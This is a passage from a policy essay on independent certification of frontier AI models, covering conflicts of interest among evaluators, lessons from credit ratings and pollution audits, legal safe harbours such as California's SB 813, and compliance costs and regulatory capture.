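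Both explanations are probably right, and an honest error can turn into a dishonest one. In July 2006 S&P adopted a new model that required 40 per cent more protection for subprime securities rated BBB. It used the model for new ratings but didn't retest existing ones. Moody's made the same choice after it revised its model. By then the agencies had reason to know that many old ratings were too high, and retesting would have angered clients and investors. An AI certifier would be similarly tempted not to retest if it found a better way to elicit dangerous abilities after certifying twenty models without it.

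Changing who pays the certifier can remove a reason to lie, but it can't supply knowledge the certifier lacks. Independent rating agencies in 2006 would still have had no record of how the new mortgages performed when house prices fell.

### When inflating a certificate pays

Suppose a certifier suspects that a model shouldn't pass. Let F be the profit it would lose by refusing, including the client's future business. Let p be the chance that people later discover the certificate was unjustified, and R the profit it would then lose because nobody trusted it. A certifier that cared only about money would issue the certificate if

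F > p × R

Suppose a certifier gains $2 million by inflating a rating and loses $30 million if it is exposed. Inflating is then profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below one in fifteen. Customers would soon notice a chatbot that often promises refunds it shouldn't. If the chance of exposure is one half, the certifier's expected loss is $15 million, so it refuses to inflate the chatbot's rating.

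Exposure is less likely for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because an attacker may never try, or investigators may never trace the attack to the model. If the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, the expected loss is $600,000 and the certifier does better by passing the model. If exposure would also come ten years from now, and the certifier discounts future money at 8 per cent a year, the expected loss falls to about $280,000 in today's money.

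R also does not grow with the size of the disaster, because a certifier can lose no more than its whole business. Its employees may have even less at stake. One banker, questioned about the terms of a deal, replied "IBG-YBG", which he explained as "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

The formula leaves out conscience and criminal law, which restrain many people, but it helps show what a reform would have to change. Having someone other than the developer choose and pay the certifier lowers F. Checking the certifier's work raises p, because it can expose a bad certificate before any catastrophe. The threat of losing a licence, as in the FRONTIER Act, raises R. But a regulatory licence lowers R, because developers would still have to buy certificates from a body that readers no longer trusted.

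The rating agencies had little reason to expect regulators to check their work. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, listed weak oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first among the causes of the failure (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010). The Senate investigators added that the law barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of rating methods.

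### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that such reforms can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

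They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the readings soon after the auditor's visit, a procedure known as back-checking.
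- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but back-checks found that about 59 per cent did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were inventing numbers. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

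Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Few studies of auditing measure whether better reports reduce harm, and this one found that they did. It helped that the regulator could punish severe violations once it knew about them.

The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't cleanly separate their effects. Random assignment and pooled payment lower F, while back-checks raise p, so the formula suggests the changes would reinforce each other.

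A regulator of frontier AI could copy most of this. A second team might repeat a random sample of the certifier's pathogen tests. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator do something similar with the developer's tests. This would catch invented or careless results, but not a danger that both teams' methods miss. That problem is smaller for factory pollution, because a probe in the chimney measures nearly what the regulator cares about.

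### Evaluators who want to be let back in

Frontier AI has so few developers that an auditor can hardly avoid depending on one of them for much of its income. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. If all its clients paid equally, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. It could take other work, but consulting for the same companies would create a new conflict of interest.

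Developers can withhold access as well as money. Evaluators need access to models before release, and they currently get it by agreement. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is secondhand, but Brundage and colleagues describe the same implicit pressure. Being a non-profit doesn't remove it. METR relies on developers for early access and receives computing credits from them (Hatheway, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, 2026). An evaluator might also soften a report for public-spirited reasons, judging that it can do more good by keeping its access than by losing it.

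People also move between developers and evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to avoid offending it, and one who has just left may still own its shares, which can't always be sold because many developers are still private companies. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, but in a small field this excludes people who are hard to replace. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that independent safety testing of frontier models employed perhaps a few hundred people full-time. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, had 15 to 20 staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no direct stake in the company.

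In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards of independence. They asked developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also asked each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. If all of these groups could publish, refusing access to one would do less to suppress criticism than it does when a developer has only one evaluator and can quietly replace it.

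California passed two laws on evaluators the same month. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, and the other, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. A register makes it easier to see who is doing audits and could help the state track complaints, but by itself it doesn't change who pays auditors or who gives them access. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers, and on what should count as an adequate audit.

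### Other ways to pay

Evaluators currently get most of their money from philanthropy and the developers. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on an audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, since an auditor may still expect a lenient report to bring more work. They list several alternatives without choosing among them, because there is little evidence about how well any of these work. The table adds the main weakness of each.

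| Who pays | Why it could help | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | Their interest stops at the policy's limit |
| A pool run by a regulator | Developers can't withdraw the fee | Politicians may cut the budget or want a popular model approved |
| Business customers in sensitive sectors | They want to know about failures that would hurt them | Each would rather let the others pay, and none bears much of a catastrophe's cost |
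| An industry-wide levy | The money doesn't depend on any one developer | Developers may control the body that spends it |

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants both companies and governments to pay into a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The sums needn't be large. If frontier developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $100 million, enough for 50 audits at the second assurance level even if each cost $2 million.

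Paying auditors from a pool changes little if the developer still picks the auditor, because auditors would still compete to please developers for a share of it. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would prevent this, but it requires several qualified auditors. With only two teams qualified to assess biological risks, a developer would soon know both well. A regulator could instead assign auditors by expertise and rotate them every few years.

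Finance shows how hard it is to change who pays after an industry has grown up around the arrangement. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured investments. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, only required a study of the idea, and the SEC never set up the board. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives for AI by the end of 2026, before auditors and developers had much to lose from a change.

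They also recommend a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies to inspect the work of firms that audit listed companies. An equivalent for AI could review test logs and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Of all these reforms, this one would do the most to raise the chance that poor audits are exposed before a catastrophe.

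### Where the comparison breaks down

Rating agencies issued enough ratings for people to judge them by results. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, and the failures were obvious within three years. Senate investigators could therefore propose that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy (Insurance Journal, 2011). A certifier of frontier AI models might assess ten a year, and none may ever cause a catastrophe, in which case a ranking based on results would not separate lenient certifiers from strict ones.

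Investors were also risking their own money, so they had some reason to care whether a rating was accurate. AI customers have less reason to care about a certifier's accuracy because they would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Without a regulator, then, almost nobody would punish a certifier for missing the risk.

Other differences are more encouraging. Today's evaluators do far fewer assessments than the rating agencies did, and most aren't trying to maximise profit. METR admitted that its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust, whereas the agencies gave confident grades to products they understood poorly. It is also harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient evaluator when few teams can run a particular test, although it can get a similar result by narrowing the scope of the evaluation or allowing less time for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard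 contracts partly to prevent this.

AI certificates don't yet carry a regulatory licence, because US law doesn't require a certificate for release. If the law changes, developers will need certificates whether or not readers trust them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. A mandate would still be worth having for developers that would otherwise avoid assessment, but it would matter more who pays the auditors and how they are inspected.

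Governments also test frontier models themselves, which they didn't do for mortgage securities. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in January 2026, so it doesn't need developers' fees, though it may still need their cooperation. Hatheway raises this objection about CAISI, its American counterpart, which relies on voluntary agreements for access to models. A legal right of access would protect public and private evaluators from the pressure to stay on good terms with developers, whoever paid them.

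## Certificates in exchange for legal protection

Customers have little reason to pay for protection against catastrophe, and no US law requires developers to get their models certified. Some lawmakers have therefore proposed an incentive that would make certified developers harder to sue if their models hurt someone. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. Whether it is a good bargain depends on how much protection the certificate brings and how thoroughly the model was examined first.

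### Six kinds of protection

Suppose someone uses version 3.1, while its certificate is in force, to grow a pathogen that makes 200 people ill. The victims sue the company for $400 million and can prove that its engineers warned managers about a weak filter a month earlier.

| What the certificate brings | What happens to the victims' case |
|---|---|
| Immunity | It fails, even though they can prove carelessness |
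| Affirmative defence | The company has to prove that it held a valid certificate, and then the case fails |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | The court starts by assuming the company was careful, but the engineers' warning can overturn that |
| Damages cap | They can win, but receive no more than a set amount, such as $100 million |
| Admissible evidence | The court weighs the certificate along with the warning and everything else |
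| Preemption | Federal law overrides state law, so state-law claims may fail if they demand more than federal rules did |

An affirmative defence can be almost as strong as immunity, since a company can easily prove that it holds a certificate. A rebuttable presumption is weaker than it sounds, because victims in an ordinary negligence case already have to prove that the company was careless. The presumption therefore mainly helps the company against victims with weak evidence. It also wouldn't protect the company from claims that don't depend on fault, such as some claims about defective products.

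### The case for the trade

Malta's voluntary certificate had no applicants in its first months, but legal protection could give developers a reason to apply, because they worry about lawsuits. If a certificate cut a company's expected legal costs by $30 million a year, the company would pay a few million for the audit even if no customer asked to see the result.

Companies also don't know what the law requires of them. Under California law, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, but courts have had little chance to decide what ordinary care means for a frontier developer. A company that tests a model for two months can't tell whether a jury, knowing that a disaster followed, would decide it should have tested for four. Some companies may hold back useful products, while others may release them and risk being held liable. If the requirements were published,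 companies would know beforehand how much care is enough.

Trading legal protection for certification can also give the public things that lawsuits don't. California's SB 813, the most developed attempt at such a trade, at first required each certifier to plan how developers would disclose incidents and the risks they detected, and which updates would need a new certificate (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). In a lawsuit, facts about incidents and risks come out years after the injury, if at all.

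### Precautions that no rule lists

The economist Steven Shavell made the classic argument against this trade in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Companies usually know more than regulators about how dangerous their products are and what it would cost to make them safer. If they have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if no rule requires it. Shavell warned that if following the rules protected companies from liability, none would do more than the rules required.

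Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so it is worth taking. Whether the company takes it depends on how much of the $50 million saving it would receive.

| Legal position | Company's saving in expected damages | Does it spend the $20 million? |
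|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $50 million | Yes |
| A presumption that defeats half of all claims | $25 million | Yes |
| A presumption that defeats three-quarters of claims | $12.5 million | No |
| Damages capped at $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| Immunity, if the certificate doesn't require the precaution | Nothing | No |
| Immunity, if the certificate does require it | $100 million, because skipping it would cost the company its immunity | Yes |

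The company takes the precaution voluntarily if it expects to pay for at least 40 per cent of the harm (20 ÷ 50). This assumes that it pays whenever its model causes harm. Under negligence law, a careful company pays nothing, which can make the incentive even stronger, provided that a court would consider it careless to skip the precaution.

Defenders of immunity can reply that the certifier should add the precaution to its requirements, which works if the certifier knows about it. But if an engineer at the company suspects that the filters miss requests hidden in computer code, the certifier may not find out until the next review. Immunity leaves the company little financial reason to investigate, although it still has some reason because it could lose its certificate if the flaw came to light.

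The California Senate Judiciary Committee applied the same reasoning to businesses that use certified models. The first version of SB 813 allowed lawsuits only over intentional misconduct, so a business would be safer from lawsuits if it didn't know about a danger. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software and puts vehicles that use it on the road anyway. One kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer.

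### Harms too large to pay for

Liability also has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the possible harm is $1 trillion instead of $10 billion. Cutting the chance of that harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent is worth $5 billion to the public. But a company with $100 billion in assets would save only $500 million in expected damages, so it would refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that achieved this, even under full liability.

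Shavell gave this as one reason for having safety rules, along with the chance that nobody sues. A victim of an epidemic might never learn that a model had helped to start it. Shavell thought that rules and liability often work best together, with each making up for some of the other's weaknesses.

Immunity might do little to weaken a company's incentive to prevent catastrophes, since liability was providing only a tenth of the right incentive. But immunity from a trillion-dollar claim is also worth much less to the company than it appears, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. A safe harbour is most valuable to developers for harms they could afford to pay for, such as vehicle crashes and wrong doses, and liability works best for those harms. A law that gave a company general immunity for passing a pathogen test would therefore weaken a useful incentive to prevent ordinary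 harms in return for a check on pathogen risk.

### Anti-terrorism products

Congress has previously offered companies legal protection in exchange for government review of their products. After the attacks of September 2001, companies said they were reluctant to sell security products because one failure might bring ruinous lawsuits. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which offers two main levels of protection for anti-terrorism technology.

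At the lower level, called designation, the Department of Homeland Security assesses how useful and effective a product is. The seller then has to carry a set amount of liability insurance, and for claims arising from an act of terrorism it owes no more than that amount and no punitive damages. At the higher level, called certification, the department reviews the design and decides whether the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use. If it approves the product, courts presume that the seller has a complete defence against such claims. Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department.

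The law sensibly gives stronger protection to products that pass a deeper review. Its insurance requirement also gives victims of a failed product some money to claim. But Congress didn't require more cover than insurers would reasonably sell. A similar rule for AI might produce a very low cap on liability, since some insurers already refuse to cover AI harms.

Such protection might extend beyond the company that holds the approval. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert in 2017 from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts, MGM asked courts to rule that the Act barred claims against it because the concert's security contractor had approval under the Act. The parties settled for up to $800 million before any court decided the question. A law that protects an AI developer would need to specify whether it also protects the developer's customers.

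The reason for the SAFETY Act also applies poorly to frontier models. The department considers whether a product is likely to reach the market without protection, and frontier developers already release their models without it. A model might help to plan an attack, whereas a bomb detector that fails lets through an attack somebody else planned.

### Medical devices and the depth of review

The Supreme Court has dealt more directly with how much regulatory review should be enough to block a lawsuit. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In two cases against the same manufacturer, the Court considered whether the law also blocked injured patients from suing under state law.

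In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the device because it was substantially equivalent to an older one. Such reviews took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for a full premarket approval. The Supreme Court allowed Lohr's claims to proceed, noting that the agency had compared the device with the older one and had not formally found it safe.

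*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during an operation. This device had been through the full process, in which the FDA weighed its safety and effectiveness. The company couldn't make changes that affected safety without permission. The Court ruled eight to one that Riegel couldn't sue the company for failing to design or label the catheter differently. Patients can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the federal requirements. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she didn't believe Congress had meant a law for protecting patients to take away so many of their claims.

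The Court was interpreting one statute, so the cases don't establish a general rule that 1,200 hours of review earns immunity. The outcomes depended on whether the government had imposed requirements on the particular device. By the reasoning in *Riegel*, the FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments wouldn't entitle a developer to legal protection, even if they took longer than an FDA approval, because the developer could release a model without a favourable opinion.

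### From regulatory markets to SB 813

Many of the AI proposals resemble the one in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set outcome targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to meet them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the targets. This could work for harms that happen often enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare for the government to tell whether a regulator was good or just lucky.

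Hadfield and Clark's plan would legally require companies to take part. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed a voluntary version in 2025 that would protect developers that opted in from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. California was already considering a similar bill, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers. McNerney's office said that developers with certificates "would be eligible for certain legal protections". Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill.

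The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect | How a victim could respond |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defence | Prove intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Produce evidence to the contrary |
| January and June 2026 | None in the legislature's summaries | No response needed |
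| Signed on 9 September 2026 | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Argue about how much weight it deserves |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee read the March 2025 version as protecting developers, businesses and end users. A coalition of consumer and technology groups objected that the defence would hold even while the attorney general was removing the certifier's designation. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued that careful companies didn't need a special defence because courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good private standard. That is a strong objection, but it doesn't help a company that wants to know beforehand which standards a court will respect.

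McNerney agreed to replace the defence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes its replacement, a presumption that protected only developers and gave way to any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it. By January 2026, the summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed no legal protection. TechNet, an industry group that had also opposed the first version, complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". In June, the bill was mainly about writing voluntary standards for auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

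GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text that Governor Newsom signed. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under the law, nobody is liable solely for failing to meet such a standard. The law doesn't create immunity, a presumption or a cap, and it doesn't require audits.

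The surviving clause mentions that someone performed an audit but not whether the company passed, and it doesn't require the auditor to be a designated IVO. The law no longer provides for certifying models, and it defines covered audits as examinations of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A company could have excellent internal controls and still sell a model that helps novices with pathogens.

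Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a commentary for businesses, calls the clause's meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. But the clause's wording doesn't favour either side. Under the companion law, AB 1405, reports of covered audits must describe the limits of the audit, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and any remedies needed for the deficiencies the auditor found. Victims could use such a report against a company that ignored it. This makes an audit more valuable to the public, but it may deter some companies from commissioning one.

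California's experience shows how hard it is to pass the stronger versions of this trade. Consumer groups opposed the legal protection, and parts of the industry opposed the certification that came with it. But nobody has tried the trade, so California's experience doesn't show that it is unworkable.

### Virginia and the RISE Act

Virginia's law, signed in April 2026 after votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, only directs a legislative commission to evaluate a framework for IVOs. Fathom's *Virginia becomes the first state to advance the Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* (2026) describes the intended reward as a seal of approval and "evidentiary support in the case of litigation". That seems closer to California's final text than to its first draft, but it is Fathom's account, and the commission could recommend something else.

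In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical descriptions of the model, including its known failures, and keep them up to date. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

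This has some logic, because the patient could still sue the doctor, who could read about the model's weaknesses before relying on it. But no independent body would have to check the developer's documents, so the bill would give strong protection in return for disclosure alone, without the assurance that a certificate is supposed to provide. It also has little to do with catastrophe, because it concerns professionals advising clients rather than people trying to start an epidemic.

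### Protection from state rules

The FRONTIER Act offers developers fewer sets of rules to follow rather than fewer lawsuits. The July 2026 version would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would preserve generally applicable laws. These presumably include negligence law, in which case victims could still sue, unlike Charles Riegel.

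This protection from state regulation would apply even to developers whose IVO had found their safeguards inadequate, and to those too small to need an IVO.

Suppose a company has trained a model above the compute threshold, earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI development over three years. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that the Illinois law requires annual independent audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so it would cover this company. The federal bill requires audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion. The July version would apparently have removed the Illinois audit requirement for this company without requiring a federal audit.

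Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum that state laws could exceed, so the company in the example would keep its Illinois audit. Developers could again face different requirements in different states, which is a drawback for industry. At a December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that the real question is whether the country has a harmonised approach, and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

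Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, accepted at the same event that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposed a proposal to restrict state laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." According to Saxena, the Great American AI Act, the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, has a three-year clause covering state laws on how developers build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but said its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

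It is reasonable to offer a single national rule when federal review is at least as deep as the state review it replaces. The July bill probably met that condition for the very largest developers, because an IVO would assess them continuously with full access to records, but it clearly didn't for the mid-sized company. A floor avoids this problem without case-by-case comparisons of federal and state review.

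### How much protection a review can justify

The device cases and the SAFETY Act both suggest that protection should increase with the depth of the review. Applied to frontier models, that might look like this:

| Review | Protection it could justify | What victims could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes its own account | None | Sue as usual |
| An auditor checks that the developer follows its own framework | The court may consider the audit | Use the auditor's findings against the company |
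| A certifier that is free to refuse tests one version against public requirements | A rebuttable presumption of care, only for the hazards tested | Show that the company knew of a danger, withheld evidence or ignored a cheap precaution |
| A public authority approves one version, sets binding requirements and controls later changes | Protection from claims that the company should have done more about the hazards reviewed | Sue for breaking the requirements or misleading the authority |

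In January 2026 only the lowest of the four assurance levels was achievable, and a review at that level relies largely on the company's word. Such a review justifies only letting a court consider the audit, so California's final text is about right for now. Justifying the presumption would require a review at roughly the second level.

The strongest protection in the table should wait until an authority can judge the hazards of AI as well as the FDA can judge those of a catheter. No current test comes close to making that possible for rare catastrophes. Even then, full immunity would be hard to justify because it would cover hazards that nobody had reviewed.

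A damages cap needs a separate justification, because a review doesn't compensate anyone. A cap makes sense if the public would otherwise lose a product it needs, and compulsory insurance or a shared fund guarantees victims at least the capped amount.

Any legal protection should apply only while the certificate still describes the product. The original SB 813 would have protected any model that held a certificate on the day of the injury. If the certifier reexamined the model only once a year, a company might rely on an outdated certificate for much of the year. A better rule would make the company prove that the certifier had examined the version that caused the harm, including its filters and tools.

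## Costs, barriers to entry and the advantage of incumbents

If certification brings legal protection or permission to sell, a company without a certificate will struggle to compete with certified companies. Critics suspect that the largest AI developers support certification for this reason. Audit fees probably wouldn't keep many rivals out, because they are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Delay, unclear standards and a shortage of assessors are more serious barriers, and they could keep out a rival whose model is as safe as those already certified.

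### Four costs

| Cost | How it varies with the size of the company | Who finds it hardest to bear |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and staff time | Mostly fixed, but rises with the number of models | Companies with little revenue |
| Delay | Lost sales rise with revenue | Companies running out of cash |
| Disclosure of secrets | Depends on what the secrets are worth | Companies with one valuable idea |
| Uncertainty about what will pass | Much the same for each application | Companies with only one model to sell |

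A company has to write a safety framework whether it has 100 employees or 10,000. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, large developers would also pay fees to cover the cost of registering them. The fewer companies on the register, the more each would pay.

A delay for certification usually costs a big company more money than a small one, but it threatens the small company's survival. Suppose a start-up spends $20 million a month and has ten months of cash left. If it waits three months for an assessment, it spends $60 million, or 30% of its cash, before its new model earns anything. An established developer might lose far more in sales but could keep selling its previous model.

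To limit the disclosure of secrets, the bill would let a developer restrict note-taking and copying and require its annual auditor to work on the company's premises. This protects documents, but an auditor who has understood a new training method will still know it when visiting the next client. The bill is also more intrusive for privately held developers, which would have to identify everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. Publicly traded developers would have to name only owners of at least 50 per cent.

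The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how expensive uncertainty can be. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe, but that the government restricted it anyway. Anthropic could still sell its older models, whereas a start-up with a single product would have had nothing to sell.

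### A fixed cost at each tier

Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year, with $2 million for an audit and $3 million for ten staff at $300,000 each. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds cover 36 months, so the annual equivalent of each threshold is a third of the stated figure.

| Company | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost as a share of AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
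| Just large enough for the middle tier | $16.7 million | $333 million | 30% | 1.5% |
| Just large enough for the top tier | $1.67 billion | $3.33 billion | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| An established leader (invented figures) | $50 billion | $40 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

As a share of revenue, the cost is a hundred times higher at the lower boundary than at the upper one. But a company at the lower boundary spends $20 on AI for every dollar it earns, so investors must be paying most of its bills. For them, the more relevant figure is the cost as a share of spending, which is 1.5 per cent and unlikely to deter anyone already willing to fund the rest. A top-tier company would also need an IVO. If that raised its total cost to $25 million, the total would be only 0.75 per cent of AI spending at the upper boundary.

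Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the bill applied only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as examples. Over three years, that threshold comes to $1.5 billion, which is 30 times the July version's revenue threshold for the middle tier. The July version could therefore reach much younger companies, but only those that spend heavily.

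Published estimates of AI compliance costs can be hard to apply to certification. The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is of very little use for estimating what an audit would cost a developer.

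According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate models from inside AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, but the announcement doesn't say that. The $1 billion is also not the price of evaluating one developer. But if regulators came to expect every large developer to spend $200 million a year on evaluation, a company at the lower boundary would have to use 60 per cent of its AI spending for it. Requirements modelled on what the leaders do voluntarily could therefore exclude companies that could easily afford an ordinary audit.

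### What happened with medical devices

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on how approval affects new entrants. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the US market with the companies that followed. The pioneers spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process, which works out to about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower.

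Stern roughly calculates that the delay costs more than 7 per cent of the total spent on bringing a device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the cost at $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million. Smith School of Business' *counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* adds that the delay takes up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. The share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among followers. This is consistent with delay deterring small companies, though they may have had other reasons for not going first.

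Stern found that approval times fell when the regulator published objective guidelines, and had little to do with how novel the technology was. This suggests that much of the delay came from uncertainty about what would pass. An AI regulator could reduce that uncertainty by publishing its tests and pass marks, except for questions it has to keep secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

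The study doesn't straightforwardly support the view that approval protects incumbents. In frontier AI, the leading companies are usually the first to reach a new capability, so they would bear most of the delay that pioneers face, and challengers could follow an approval process the regulator had already worked out. A small company with a new kind of design would be most at risk.

Researchers disagree about how much medical device regulation is worth its cost. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared American and European rules and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American testing, although testing also raises entry costs and delays products. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarises research by Parker Rogers, which found that lighter regulation can speed up innovation and help small and less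 experienced companies, and may even improve safety. The summary estimates that further deregulation could bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year, but only if the same relationship holds across some 2,500 types of device. None of these devices could cause harm on the scale of an epidemic, so the results are more useful for estimating the costs of AI certification than its benefits.

### The capture argument

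Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they regulate. Applied to AI certification, the argument runs as follows:

1. The leading developers support certification.
2. They can bear its cost more easily than their challengers can.
3. They help to write its requirements.
4. So certification will protect them from competition.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is the best-known critic of this kind. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) recounts. In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

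The first premise is true of the two companies Sacks considers the leaders. Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to the newsletter Amuse on X, which relays reports in the Washington Examiner. Meta's position is less clear. Mark Zuckerberg signed the voluntary White House accord, but that doesn't show he wants a legal requirement. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

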